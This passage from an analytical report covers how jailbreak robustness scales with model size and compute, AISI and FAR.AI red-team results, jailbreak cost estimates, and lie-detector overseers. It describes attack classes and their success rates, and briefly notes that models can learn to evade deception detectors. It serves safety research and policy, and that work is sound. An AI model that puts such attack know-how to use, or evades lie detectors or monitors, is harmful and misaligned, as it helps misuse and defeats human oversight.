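Larger models might still reverse the advantage, because k can change even if s doesn't. Suppose the defender in the example also moves to a larger model that takes 20 times as much computation to attack for the same amount of adversarial training. The attacker now needs 200 times the original computation, while the defender uses only 100 times as much for adversarial training. In the experiments, the attacker's advantage did shrink as models grew, and Howe and colleagues concluded that defenders could eventually come out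 ahead if the trend continued, though they were extrapolating from models with at most about 12 billion parameters. This calculation also leaves out the cost of building and running the larger model, which a company would probably pay anyway for its capability. Gleave added that a more capable model is also more valuable to exploit, so attackers may be willing to spend more.

The defender's and attacker's compute aren't directly comparable either. A defender does adversarial training once to protect every conversation, while A is the compute an attacker uses on a single input. Comparing the two makes the defender's position look worse than it is against attackers who have to start afresh each time. A universal jailbreak removes the defender's advantage, because the attacker only has to find it once, and Howe and colleagues didn't measure how much compute that would take.

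Their models were small by current standards, and most of the results concern classifiers. The focus on classifiers is only partly a drawback, since the monitors that companies put around their models are often classifiers too. The bigger limitation is that they tested adversarial training alone, whereas a company would combine it with filters and other measures. They also generated their training examples with a compute-intensive attack, and thought that a more efficient way of finding examples could shift the slope in the defender's favour.

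### Attacks that stay cheap

A model can become much harder to attack in one way and barely harder in another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured this in chat models. They borrowed a measure from computer security called the work factor, which is the effort needed to break a system. For each attack, they recorded the average computation spent per request by the time half of 200 harmful requests had succeeded. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

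| Attack | Trillions of operations for 50% success, small to large model | Increase | Success within ten tries, small to large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's internal calculations | 20.0 to 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% to 73% |
| Another AI rewrites the request after each failure | 15.5 to 38.9 | 2.5-fold | 99% to 97% |
| Ready-made ways of disguising the request | 8.2 to 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% to 94% |

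The 20-fold increase in compute is less impressive than it looks, because it allows only about a third more searching. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and nearly all the guided attack's compute goes to running the model, so each step takes about 15 times as much. The success rate did fall to 73%, but ten steps is a short search for this kind of attack, and Howe and colleagues ran theirs for up to 128.

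The bottom row is the most relevant to misuse of a company's chatbot. Ready-made disguises need little skill and no access to the model's parameters, and they worked on 94% of requests to the larger model. The company also pays to run its model, so a rise in that cost deters an outsider only if the company passes it on. The guided attack needs the parameters, but an attacker can develop it on a downloaded model. Attack strings developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion parameters. The rate then levelled off, so more computation of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

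Later training sometimes made models less robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open-weight model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Before any training as an assistant, the model answered every harmful request within ten tries. After it learned to imitate good example answers, the ready-made disguises succeeded 50% of the time. Their success rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The other two attacks followed the same pattern, but less steeply. This is probably because the later stages included few adversarial requests and did little to reinforce the model's refusals.

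Safety training also had mixed effects. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, it cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised the guided attack's from 36% to 67%. The training had used harmful requests in ordinary language, while the guided attack produces strings unlike anything people write. Protection also varied by subject. Breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime, so the average overstated its protection against cybercrime, which matters more for catastrophic misuse.

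These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and an AI judge classified each attack as a success or failure. The attacks weren't tailored to each model's defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

### Letting the model think for longer

Developers can also spend more computation when a model answers. KataGo does something similar by looking ahead before each move, with mixed results against attacks. The adversary that made it end games too early stopped working once KataGo examined just 32 positions. The ring attack kept working, though its success rate fell from 97% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, with 50 games at each of the two higher settings. At ten million positions, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

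Looking ahead helped more after adversarial training. After nine rounds of it, the program lost 81% of games to one new adversary when it examined 512 positions, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. This eightfold increase in search helped the defended program more than a 2,400-fold increase had helped the original, which suggests that extra search works best when the network can already recognise the danger some of the time. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games even when the program searched much deeper.

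For language models, the equivalent is to let a model reason at length before it answers. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, as suggesting that this can reliably improve robustness. If so, it would support the hope that scale brings robustness, because companies already pay for longer reasoning to make models more capable. It would be worth testing against attackers who have trained against the longer-thinking model, since defences in Go usually held only until the adversary could adapt.

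### Lie detectors on larger models

If the helper version of the argument is right, AI overseers will remain exploitable as models grow. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested one such overseer, a lie detector, on models with up to 405 billion parameters. The detector is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When training data is being prepared, it sends suspicious answers to a reliable but expensive expert reviewer and the rest to a cheap reviewer that lies can fool. With the detector set to catch 99% of deceptive answers, undetected deception after training fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. This is evidence against the prediction, although 14% is still a lot. The method also required a detector trained on similar material. For one Qwen model, when detectors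 were trained on other data and set to catch 90% of lies, false alarms on honest answers rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%, which would make expert review impractical.

Other evidence is less favourable. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four kinds of lie detector on 31 open-weight models. All four worked better on more capable models when the researchers told the models to lie, but the detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. FAR.AI's *The Deception Problem* (2026) warned that models can also learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest, the failure that the helper version describes.

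## Tests of deployed models and their safeguards

Few of the language models in those experiments had the filters or monitors that commercial chatbots usually have. The UK AI Security Institute tests commercial systems by posing as an attacker, with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of this work. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

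### How long experts need

An expert took about ten minutes to get biological misuse answers from one leading model, using an attack that was already public. The same kind of test on another leading model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The Institute reported this as a 40-fold difference in effort, and it expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours.

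Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, gave two further comparisons.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

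Davies attributed the progress to companies' investment in targeted defences, such as separate monitors and extra training, and said there was little sign that models had become robust just by getting smarter. His evidence came from a public competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but scores on a difficult science exam accounted for under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

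The second row of the table is the best evidence for his reading. It covers a single model, so differences in general capability can't explain why breaking the safeguards took five hours on biology and ten minutes on other subjects. But investment may not fully explain the gap. The UK AI Security Institute pointed out that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people. The other two rows are weaker evidence because they compare different models, and all the times depend on the skill of one team.

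Greater capability can also create new weaknesses. A model may understand a disguised request that the weaker model monitoring it fails to recognize, so a company that upgrades only the main model could make its system less secure.

The Institute's red-team posts up to late November 2026 include no second edition of the report, but there is newer evidence that layered defences can fail. In 2025, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported defeating a set of layered filters 71% of the time. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that it could automatically generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

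### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to compare companies' safeguards under identical conditions. As Timm, Struppek and colleagues describe in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the team combined 67 components, mostly adapted from publicly shared jailbreaks, into 1,500 attacks. It chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

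The attacks covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack worked on a request if the model gave a detailed, relevant answer containing at least half of the harmful content on a prepared list. The team first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. An attack that worked on three-quarters of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

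The team tested SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |

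Expertise mattered even with this fixed set of components. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. The true rates may be higher, because in a sample of answers the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the amount spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend if they tried attacks one at a time and stopped at the first that worked reliably. Their formula can be written as

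cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of attacks that pass a quick screen on eight requests. Confirming that a passing attack is universal takes 103 attempts in total. V is the number of attacks in the pool, W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the confirmation, and R raises the cost if the successful attacks are mostly variations on one idea.

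Suppose that an attempt costs two cents, 5% of attacks pass the screen, 1% are universal, and R is 2. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per attack and goes through 100 attacks, which costs $25.50. Correcting for the near-duplicates doubles this to $51.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. These figures exclude biology, where the team's cost estimates list no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, therefore wrongly states that $58 is enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain.

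When the team found no universal jailbreak, it set W, the average number in the pool, to about 3. With an average of three, there would be a 5% chance of finding none. The $14,000 figure is therefore a minimum that depends on how many attacks the team tried, and twice as many failures would have doubled it. Comparing $58 with $14,000 also mixes the two methods. Under the second method, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at least 70 to 140 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5 outside biology.

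The biology results again suggest that the gap depends more on where companies direct their efforts than on how capable their models are. Grok and Gemini resisted these attacks in biology but not on chemical weapons or explosives. In biology, ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3, and none were against its successor, Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did as badly as 4.3 or worse in the other four domains.

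### What the leaderboard leaves out

Timm and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance and excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which are usually more powerful and more expensive. A model can therefore pass the test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps adapting. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they don't include the cost of anyone's time.

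The team also didn't check whether the answers were correct. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard on The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave cited one study in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and newer research from Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models. He thought developers shouldn't rely on jailbroken models giving bad advice.

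Another limitation is that the leaderboard uses only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. When the team sent the test requests without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked all of them before the model began to answer. This is good security, but it may come with a high false positive rate. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model.

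Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results shouldn't be taken as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google tests extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. His point about severity is fair, since the score weights every request in a domain equally and doesn't measure how much an answer would help an attacker. But differences in severity don't explain why the same attacks failed against two competitors.

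FAR.AI also tests safeguards for AI companies and advises them on improvements, so it has a professional interest in persuading developers that safeguards need work. However, *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from another security company, F5, also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest.

A test by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, shows how much results can depend on the method. In May 2026, before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, its investigators needed less than half a day to get detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). FAR.AI's fixed attacks had found no universal jailbreak in the earlier versions it tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The investigators had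 an easier task, because they needed only a plan for a particular attack, not a universal jailbreak. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the investigation, Brinsa (2026) counted four covert tests across two scenarios, which is too few to rank the companies.

### Later models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released after FAR.AI's July tests. It reports the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds.

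| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, someone seeking one harmful answer about biology would have an even chance of success after about 11 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 24 on GPT-6.2 Astra. One success is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, so the figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's. They suggest that companies still differ, though by less than one might expect from the July results.

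In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the model that was hardest to attack to 11.4% for the easiest. Even at 0.3%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts if each attempt were independent, though account bans could stop many attackers well before then.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

A reported jailbreak also contributed to US government restrictions on two Anthropic models. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government used export controls to restrict it and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributed the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic had since addressed. A later edition, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*,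 attributed them more broadly to national security concerns about the models' cyber capabilities.

The two explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak matters more when the model is skilled at hacking. But it isn't clear that the safeguards were weak. A week after the withdrawal, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that outsiders didn't know how severe the problem was, or whether it was a jailbreak at all. According to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, Anthropic said that a narrow method had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company added that thousands of hours of testing, some by the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had found no universal jailbreak.

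FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after it returned on July 1, so the model's perfect result applies to the version with stricter cybersecurity monitors.

### Why FAR.AI became more optimistic

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. To meet it, a model must not reliably give harmful help in the five domains when someone uses known or easily discovered jailbreaks of the kinds tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* described every weakness it had found as fixable, because each involved a known class of attack that other companies were already using defences against. Those defences include monitors that read the model's inputs, reasoning, internal activity and outputs.

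In 2023, FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI at 20%. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he had spent much of his career arguing that attackers had the advantage, but now thought that defenders had it "with the right technologies". He limited this claim to stopping language models from giving detailed harmful help over a long conversation. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing one label, but to get help with a weapon, they have to keep the model working on a harmful task through thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Gleave said that even a jailbroken model's reasoning usually reveals what it is about to do, so monitoring that reasoning would be his first choice of defence.

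This is a real change of view, but the 2023 forecast and the 2026 claim set different standards. The forecast required that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A model can meet the Minimal Standard and still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, including the Institute's technique of February 2026. Gleave estimated that a determined expert could still break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in weeks. That would be much longer than the ten minutes some models lasted in the Institute's tests, and long enough to discourage many attackers, but a well-funded group could afford weeks of expert work.

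Gleave was also less hopeful about some of the defences that Greenblatt's plan depends on. He thought account bans were weak for now, because people can buy access through resellers, and suggested requiring a minimum deposit to make new accounts more expensive. He warned that several monitors reading the same internal activity may fail together. He doubted that companies could be as strict about cybersecurity as about biology, since malicious software closely resembles ordinary software and programming is a large part of their business.

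The defences may be available, but they take time to build. Timm and colleagues attributed the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic had deployed by May 2025 and OpenAI by July 2025. Some developers may not be trying very hard to build them. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported similar universal jailbreaks to two companies, one treated this as an emergency and the other replied that the problem wasn't on its roadmap.

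### How long closed models stay ahead

All of this matters less if an attacker can download an equally capable model. O'Gara had assumed that closed models would remain more dangerous than open-weight ones for several years. That assumption still holds, but closed models are only months ahead. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate that open-weight models trailed by four to eight months, and said that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. F5 reported in August 2026 that the capability gap was still narrowing but the security gap was not. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October, described Chinese open-weight models as helping China catch up with the United States.

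Open-weight models remain very easy to misuse. Someone who downloads one can remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitors with little effort, and the developer can't repair a weakness in copies that people already have. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98–100% of the time. One was a public jailbreak for the previous version that still worked unchanged. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4% under attack.

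A lag of months still has some value. The Institute described it as a buffer in which governments and companies can prepare for a capability before it becomes cheap and widely available. Hospitals could install software updates, and regulators could tighten controls on dangerous materials. But if safeguards take a year to develop and open-weight models catch up in four to eight months, a company that starts only when its model becomes dangerous will finish after open-weight models have caught up. To finish in time, it would have to build the safeguards in advance or reuse those from earlier models.

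Gleave expected that if every American developer adopted the best current safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He favoured filtering the training data of open-weight models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. He said developers have been slow to adopt this method because nobody wants to interfere with the most expensive stage of building a model.
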